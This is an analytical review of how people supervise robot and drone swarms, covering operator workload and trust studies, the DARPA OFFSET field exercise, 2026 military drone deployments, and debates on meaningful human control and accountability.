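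Asking the operator at selected moments can also protect plan quality. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios*, removing the human check on the language model's plans lowered the plan quality score from 9.8 to 5.9 and the average number of finished tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. In the user study, specialists interacted with the system more often than non-specialists (1.1 times against 0.3) and produced better plans. Few interventions can therefore mean either that the system is working well or that the operator doesn't know when to intervene. The experiment supports keeping a person involved, but it did not measure awareness, so it doesn't settle the dispute over how autonomy affects awareness.

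### The cost of telling the operator

A machine that changes how work is divided between itself and the operator must notify the operator, who may otherwise keep sending requests that the collective no longer needs. But every message takes some of the operator's attention. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants monitored several drones that acted on their own and explained their actions. The median workload scores were 66.0 and 72.5 in the two simpler scenarios, and 86.0 and 84.5 in the two where several events happened together.

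The explanations may not have caused the overload, because the busier scenarios had more events as well as more messages. Showing each event next to the action it caused reduced the overload and helped people distinguish the drones' actions. For an operator with four collectives, a note such as "II: deciding alone, you are busy with III" would likewise show the cause next to the action. An explanation of the pupil readings behind the change could wait until after the mission.

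### Estimating trust

Besides overload, an operator's trust in a collective could be a reason to shift autonomy. Software that could estimate this trust might prompt an operator who trusts the collective too much to look more closely, and show one who trusts it too little why the collective prefers its site.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, fitted such a model to data from 51 people. Each supervised a ring of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors, and could widen the ring to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably. Participants also solved subtraction problems for points. They reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points, and if they went 45 seconds without reporting, the simulation paused and prompted them for a report.

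The model updates trust at each step:

T_next = A·T + B·P + G

T is the current level of trust, and P is how quickly the robots have been finding survivors lately, compared with a benchmark based on the whole session. A sets how much of the old trust carries over, B sets how strongly performance counts, and G is a constant push. The model uses one set of constants when performance is above the benchmark and another when it is below, which lets trust fall faster than it recovers. (Extra rules keep T between 0% and 100%.)

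The team grouped people by their values of A and found three types. About 59% responded similarly to good and bad performance, 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the opposite. Models for each type had a lower maximum error on a new session than one model for everybody. For the two smaller types, they also outperformed models fitted to each individual, probably because a single session gives too little data about one person. A system could therefore assign a new operator to a type after a short trial instead of interrupting them throughout the day.

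The percentages make the types look more solid than they are. They correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, which adds up to 49 rather than 51, and four people are few to base a type on. For the group that loses trust quickly, the fitted value of B is negative. Taken literally, this means that better performance lowers these people's trust within each set of constants, so the model may be capturing something else, such as a steady drift over the session.

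High trust can be justified, so to detect misplaced trust, software would have to compare its estimate of an operator's trust with the collective's real reliability. For M1, that reliability depends on whether the best site is near or far. Williams and colleagues leave it to future work to adjust a system using their estimates. Their results make one part of mixed initiative more practical, but do not show that operators do better when a machine acts on an estimate of their trust.

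### Adding a second operator

A team can also relieve an operator by adding another person. In *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms* (Miyauchi, 2024), 52 people worked in pairs with 20 simulated robots. Each person steered a lead robot through an arena, saw only what that robot saw, and brought followers to tasks that needed between one and twelve of them. Other robots formed a chain that kept the two groups in contact. In one ten-minute trial, the partners could send each other robots along this chain. In the other, they could not, so they had to meet at the larger tasks.

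| | With sharing | Without sharing | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between the groups | 1.45 m | 0.98 m | <0.0001 |
| Distance the robots travelled | 10.39 m | 11.14 m | 0.044 |
| Workload (1–7) | 3.59 | 3.31 | 0.056 |

Sharing robots let partners work further apart and slightly reduced the robots' travel, but pairs scored slightly higher without it. The difference in scores was not significant (p = 0.112). Partners who shared had to make requests, answer them and wait for robots to arrive, which may have contributed to their slightly higher workload, although that increase fell just short of statistical significance.

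Fourteen pairs could talk, and the other twelve could communicate only through the interface. Those who talked averaged 103 points, against 96 for the others (p = 0.03). There was no sign in the workload scores that talking was a burden.

Everyone in Miyauchi's experiment had a partner, so it cannot show whether two operators have less to do than one. Each person also had to steer a robot constantly, which takes more attention than sending a few requests to a collective. Two operators could split four collectives evenly, but the collectives' search areas overlap, so the operators would still have to agree on who gets which site.

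### Why handing over work does not always reduce workload

| Study | What the machine or partner took over | Workload | What the operator still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav, Jörg and Jain | Steering the helper's path | Lower | Choose commands and their timing |
| *Melding LLM and temporal logic* | Drafting the swarm's plans | Lower | Check plans and deal with failures |
| Aygun and colleagues | Locating the exact tube and giving reminders | No comparison reported | Switch tubes off and on, mark the map |
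| Miyauchi | Supplying robots on request | Slightly higher, not significant | Negotiate with a partner and wait |
| *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms* | Responding to events | Higher when there were more actions to follow | Follow and judge each action |

Workload fell when the machine took over laborious execution and the operator could quickly judge the result. When a machine makes a choice, the operator still has to judge whether it is good. That may be why the four-collective trial found no significant difference in overall workload between collectives that deliberated and collectives that waited for orders. Hussein and Abbass similarly argue that more autonomy turns the operator's work into supervision, which can mean taking in a lot of information and switching often between tasks.

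The baseline also matters, because almost any help would make fully manual planning easier. The planning study compared its language model with manual planning, and non-specialists took 48 seconds per plan with the model and 101 seconds without it.

Time pressure can add more to an operator's workload than autonomy removes. An operator may feel more relief when the collective pauses for an answer than when it does more of the deciding itself, though pausing slows the decision.

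The size of the benefit also depends on how it is measured. In the planning study, the questionnaire and the physiological readings showed benefits of different sizes. When people rate a task they have just done well, it can even be uncertain whether the change helped or hurt. A test of system-adjusted autonomy for collectives would therefore need to record decisions, awareness and workload together. It would also need to compare relief given when the operator is overloaded with the same amount given at random times.

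## Field exercises, deployed swarms and the question of who answers

Operators in the laboratory supervised drones that never crashed, ran out of battery or lost contact. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried the same task outdoors in a programme called OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which sent large groups of small robots into mock towns on army training grounds. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the workload of the people in command during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Its answer is a firm yes, though the figure of 100 depends on which robots one counts.

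### One commander and a mock town

Their team's system, CCAST, used ground rovers and small multi-rotor drones that cost between $750 and $3,900 each. Coded tags around the town stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and pieces of intelligence. Some tags were active, so an "enemy" could disable a nearby robot until a "medic" revived it. The commander saw the robots only on a model of the town, through a virtual reality headset.

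On 16 November, when visitors came to watch, the team had 91 physical robots ready. In the first 35 minutes the commander sent out 74 of them, many of them more than once because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The count later reached 103 vehicles, but only after the team added 30 simulated ones, which the commander handled in the same way. Two days later the team had 140 physical and 50 simulated vehicles, but two commanders shared the work and sent out 110 between them. In the three shifts that Adams and colleagues describe in detail, nobody directed 100 physical robots alone.

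A second team, from Northrop Grumman, took part in the same exercise. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, report that one user of the team's system controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. This figure comes from the system's maker. Adams and colleagues record that the Northrop Grumman team brought 181 vehicles to a joint shift, which is consistent with the figure but doesn't show how much one person did with them.

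### What the commander chose and what the software chose

Before each shift, the CCAST team wrote a mission plan in stages. The commander started each stage with a signal and could also order extra "tactics", such as inspecting the outside of a building. For each tactic, the commander could name individual robots or a group, or let a central program called the dispatcher pick suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes, tried to avoid each other and flew home when they had finished. When a robot recognised a tag, the software triggered the response the tag required, so the exercise is a poor guide to how people would approve the use of real force.

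Unlike the collectives in the site-selection experiments, these robots did not compare options or wait for a quorum. Taranta and colleagues write that "multi-robot system" describes their system more accurately than "swarm". OFFSET is therefore good evidence about one person directing many robots, but weak evidence about a person sharing a decision with a collective that deliberates.

The CCAST swarm also faced limits that had little to do with its operator. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), its designers wanted one person to be able to run up to 250 vehicles, but all of them had to leave from a cramped launch area. After a large launch, many robots blocked one another's paths, and the commander sometimes had to nudge them free.

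### What overloaded the commanders

Every five seconds, software turned readings such as heart rate, breathing, posture and voice into a workload score, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores from twelve shifts, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams and colleagues print 3.2%, but the percentages here and below are calculated from their counts.

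| Shift | Vehicles | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, in a hotel conference room | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 18:00, same room and commander | Up to 93 simulated | 0% |
| 14 November, 3.5 hours outdoors | About 90 physical, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with visitors | 74 physical sent out | 16.2% |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 103 sent out, some simulated | 4.7% |
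| 17 November, high wind and radio failures | Between 2 and about 125 in use | 6.1% |
| 18 November, two commanders, one of them measured | 190 available | 0% |

The size of the swarm explains little of the overload. The shift with the highest share of overload had only 26 simulated vehicles, while the same commander had no overload that evening with up to 93. The visitors seem to have mattered more. Fifteen minutes before the start, the commander on duty rated their stress at the maximum, and they began ordering new tactics to clear jams at the launch area. On an ordinary day, commanders usually gave the robots time to sort out such jams.

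Equipment failures also put pressure on the commanders. The longest unbroken overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came on 17 November, when the radio network kept dropping out while the commander was trying to command 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, the team launched physical drones in strong wind while the display was receiving no position data. Some began to fall out of the sky. The commander could not start recalling drones of that model until six minutes after the launch, once the data had returned.

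One commander described feeling "red lined" during a task that called for only simulated drones. The dispatcher assigned physical and simulated vehicles without distinguishing between them, so the commander had to pick the drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing among the real ones. The commander described "flying blind" on another occasion, when the positions on the display were half a minute or more out of date.

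Both commanders, whom Adams and colleagues do not identify, had helped to develop the system. They had worked on the project since 2017 and spent three to eight hours a week with the interface, far more practice than the operators in the four-collective experiment had. Their performance shows what experts can do, but it is weak evidence of how an ordinary emergency coordinator would cope.

The shift with two commanders gave mixed results, much as in Miyauchi's experiment with pairs. One commander, the only one the sensors recorded, found that sharing the town lowered the workload. The other found the work harder, because they had to explain every action near the boundary and work out who had caused what.

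### Measuring workload with faulty instruments

The large number of workload scores makes them look much more reliable than they are. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload with a constant, the average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. That constant cannot show when an operator had too much to look at. The noise meter failed in every shift, and the team replaced its missing readings with random draws around the average. The neural networks that produced the scores were trained on a laboratory task.

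On 11 November, neither the microphone nor the noise meter delivered usable data, so only a chest strap was still contributing. Of all twelve shifts, that day's 15:00 shift had the highest average workload score from the software but the lowest ratings from the commander. Across the shifts, average scores and self-ratings are essentially unrelated (a correlation of about −0.1, calculated from the published averages). Either the software or the commanders misjudged the workload, and the data don't show which.

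Adams and colleagues recognise that stress distorted part of the score, but argue that the scores still rose and fell with the number of tasks. At the start of the visitors' shift, the software rated the physical workload of the commander, who was barely moving, at 61, while the commander rated it at 18. The shifts described in detail broadly support the link between the scores and the number of tasks.

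The exercise had no control condition. Nobody ran the same mission with 50 robots, a different division of work or no commander, and the published results cover workload rather than the swarm's performance. The statement that the commanders completed their missions therefore rests on the team's judgement.

The exercise revealed problems that a twenty-minute simulation would miss. Shifts lasted up to three and a half hours, and over the two hours of the visitors' shift the commander's fatigue rating rose from 18 to 67 out of 100. Cold weather affected the hand controllers, so the commanders kept them inside their clothes before use. Although one operator gave the orders, a crew had to change the drones' batteries, watch for accidents and walk through the launch area to revive disabled drones.

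### Exercises and announcements in 2026

Later exercises have been larger and closer to combat, though published accounts cover equipment more than operators. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* covers a US Army experiment in July 2026 that involved nearly 10,000 troops from five countries and more than 90 technologies, including AI-enabled command systems. In August, soldiers at Fort Bragg tried out uncrewed systems for breaching obstacles, as Oliverio (2026) describes in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports a live-fire demonstration that combined coordinated drone strikes with ground robots and existing missiles.

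The US Department of War is also developing software that would let one person direct a mixed fleet. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the department launched a competition for the software in January 2026 and announced progress on 19 November. An officer involved said that the programme "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and is building tools that reduce workload. This is a statement of purpose from the system's buyers. Testing it would require comparing operators with and without the software, and Fort Campbell shows that workload is hard to measure well outdoors.

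### One operator, several drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made the number of drones per operator a question for combat as well as exercises. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and increasingly uses machines to hold its front line. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that one Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, has one pilot run a raid by five bombers to save manpower. The shortage of people is a strong reason to give each operator more drones, but it does not show that operators' decisions stay as good.

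Militarnyi, in *Drone Swarms* (2026), calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war, because people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. A hundred drones launched together are a mass attack, but they are a collective only if they coordinate with one another. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Ukraine already uses true swarm systems and urge NATO to follow quickly.

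The clearest official description of what the operator decides and what the system decides is about cargo drones. In *Multi-drone control* (2026), the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine explains that the operator marks an area on a map and the system calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

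| | CCAST at Fort Campbell | Ukrainian cargo drones | M2 collectives in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the task or place | The commander | The operator | The collective, unless the operator steps in |
| Who picks the robots | The dispatcher or the commander | The whole group goes | The drones recruit one another |
| Who plans the routes | Each robot | The system, for the group | Each drone |
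| Who controls the last step | The robots, by preset responses | The operator, by hand | The collective |

The ministry says that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of using the system. It does not give the number of deliveries, and more drones, better weather or a quieter front could also have contributed. The technology's use is much better established than the size of its benefit.

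Manual control at the end of the flight also limits how many drones one person can run. If each drone needs two minutes of manual control, five drones must arrive at least two minutes apart to avoid waiting, and the last finishes at least eight minutes after the first. If they arrive together, four have to circle while their batteries drain. Automating the rest of the flight removes most of the operator's work, but the drones still have to queue for the final stage, where the operator matters most.

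For strikes, the number of aircraft per pilot doesn't show who approves the use of force. One pilot with five bombers could confirm each target separately, or approve a single target and leave the rest to software.

### Search and rescue

In disaster response, most of the evidence comes from trials. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 real-world search missions. Operators stepped in to send robots to promising areas first and to guide them through places where the robots tended to make mistakes. Watching the robots work alone raised the operators' trust, but the operators did not always understand what the robots were doing, even after successful missions.

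Drones that assess casualties from the air raise a harder problem, because the decision is who gets help first. Longo reviews the research for a Dutch project that develops human-swarm teams. In one study, a drone's heart rate estimates were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall, and a third of the recordings gave no reading. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected the result. Most studies of such systems have used only healthy volunteers, acted injuries or small samples.

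One triage protocol has an extra category, "violet", for people who show no signs of life, because its designers consider it unethical to declare a person dead from a distance. They set that limit before any supervisor looks at a screen.

### Choices that should stay with a person

The violet category is an example of a wider argument that people should keep some choices even if machines make them more accurately. If a swarm could predict better than any doctor which of two trapped people would survive longer, choosing whom to dig out first would still mean ranking one person's claim above another's, and someone has to be able to defend that ranking to the families. Longo calls this "appropriate human judgment", which reserves for people the decisions that involve moral choices, unusual cases or taking responsibility, while a swarm can search, map and detect hazards alone.

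A related idea, "meaningful human control", requires the system to respond to the facts and to the reasons of the people in charge. If a commander learns that a school is empty, the search must be able to move elsewhere. It also requires at least one responsible person or institution to understand what the system can do and accept their part in its actions. Neither condition requires anyone to steer each drone. Longo emphasizes control over the mission's purpose, its limits, the sorting of people into categories, and the review afterwards.

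The case against requiring human approval is strongest in war. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, insisting on approval could lead to more deaths, and a country fighting for survival may feel that it can't accept the delay. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* frames the question as a balance between survival, autonomy and ethics. Some theorists add that autonomous systems protect soldiers from guilt and trauma. Longo disputes this with research on drone operators, who can feel closer to the people they watch through sensors than the distance would suggest. They may feel remorse even when they broke no rule.

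### Approval in name only

Critics who share the aim of human control doubt that requiring a person's approval achieves it. In the radar experiment by Kaza and colleagues, people needed about 12 seconds to examine one object. At that rate, if a swarm flags 15 possible targets in two minutes, a person can examine only ten in that time. The person must then delay the other five or approve them without examining them properly. If the person approves all 15, the record would contain 15 approvals either way.

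Longo cites four requirements for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An operator with four M2 collectives only partly meets the first two, because a single investigate request influences few drones and the display doesn't show why a site has support. Operators who can overrule a machine also don't necessarily know when to do it, and some abandoned the best available sites.

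An obvious remedy is for people to make decisions earlier, when there is less hurry. At Fort Campbell, one commander found the prepared mission plans "fairly low workload" because a signal started a whole stage. But when new intelligence came in, the commander had no practical way to change the plan and had to react with separate tactics, which took far more effort. Approval in advance therefore works best when the situation develops as the planners expected, which often doesn't happen in disasters and battles.

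Explanations help only if the operator can act on them. Longo warns that displaying confidence scores can satisfy a rule about explainability without giving anyone a chance to check or correct a classification. Triage experiments suggest a partial solution, since medical staff stayed more engaged when an AI system advised them or did tasks they delegated than when it did the triage by itself.

### Who takes the blame

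When many people contribute to a decision, nobody may be clearly responsible for it. After a harmful outcome, the designers can say they built only an early version, the testers that it met the requirements, the managers that they followed expert advice, and the operator that the system acted alone. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. It can mean that nobody deserves blame, that nobody can explain the decision to the people harmed or to the public, or that nobody was in a position to prevent the harm.

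In practice, the blame often falls on the person nearest the machine. Longo uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Fort Campbell case, which mixed real and simulated vehicles, shows how this could happen. If the commander had picked a real drone by mistake and it had injured a member of the safety crew, the log would have shown only the commander's wrong selection. But the causes would also have included a dispatcher that didn't separate real from simulated vehicles, a decision to test both together and an instruction to sort them by hand.

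Longo proposes assigning duties in advance and matching them to what each person can control. Interface engineers would answer for showing uncertainty honestly, operators for when they step in, mission commanders for the goals and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures. Logs should also record what the operator could see at the time, because an entry reading only "approved" makes an uncertain guess look like a considered judgement. This would make blame fairer, but only if organisations are willing to keep records that may count against them.

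The question of who answers for a swarm also arises outside war. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams expects that drone delivery at scale will need one person to be responsible for many drones. The exercise measured only supervision, which is different from being accountable for what the drones do.

### Objections to monitoring the operator

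System-adjusted autonomy is meant to relieve overloaded operators before they make mistakes they would be blamed for. Longo raises four objections to the constant measurement it requires.

- Employers could use the data for discipline or fitness checks as well as promotions. In a military unit or a fire service, a person may not feel free to refuse, so consent means little.
- Operators who can't tell why the level of autonomy changed may rely on the system too much or be unable to step in.
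- If the software takes over whenever a decision gets hard, operators lose the practice that would teach them to judge hard cases. They may still be legally responsible for those cases.
- Models trained on typical people may misread operators who are neurodivergent, such as some autistic people, and respond with closer supervision or less trust in their abilities.

Any operator's workload can be misread. At Fort Campbell, a system that adjusted autonomy based on the physical workload score could have taken work away from a commander who was only nervous about the visitors.

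Refusing all monitoring is also risky, because an overloaded operator may miss a casualty. Longo accepts monitoring under strict limits on how the data may be used. Without those limits, an operator gains little from being able to see and contest every shift in autonomy, because a manager can still read the heart-rate log.

### What governments have committed to

Official positions agree that people must stay involved but are vague about how. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires systems that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't say that a person must approve each strike. Longo notes that the EU's AI Act treats systems for emergency dispatch and emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. The Act does not cover systems built only for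 military use, so its strict rules could apply to swarm software used in flood response but not to the same software in a purely military system.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Without a written text, "involved" could mean that a person checks every target, or that a person approves a list in the morning and the machines act on their own for the rest of the day.
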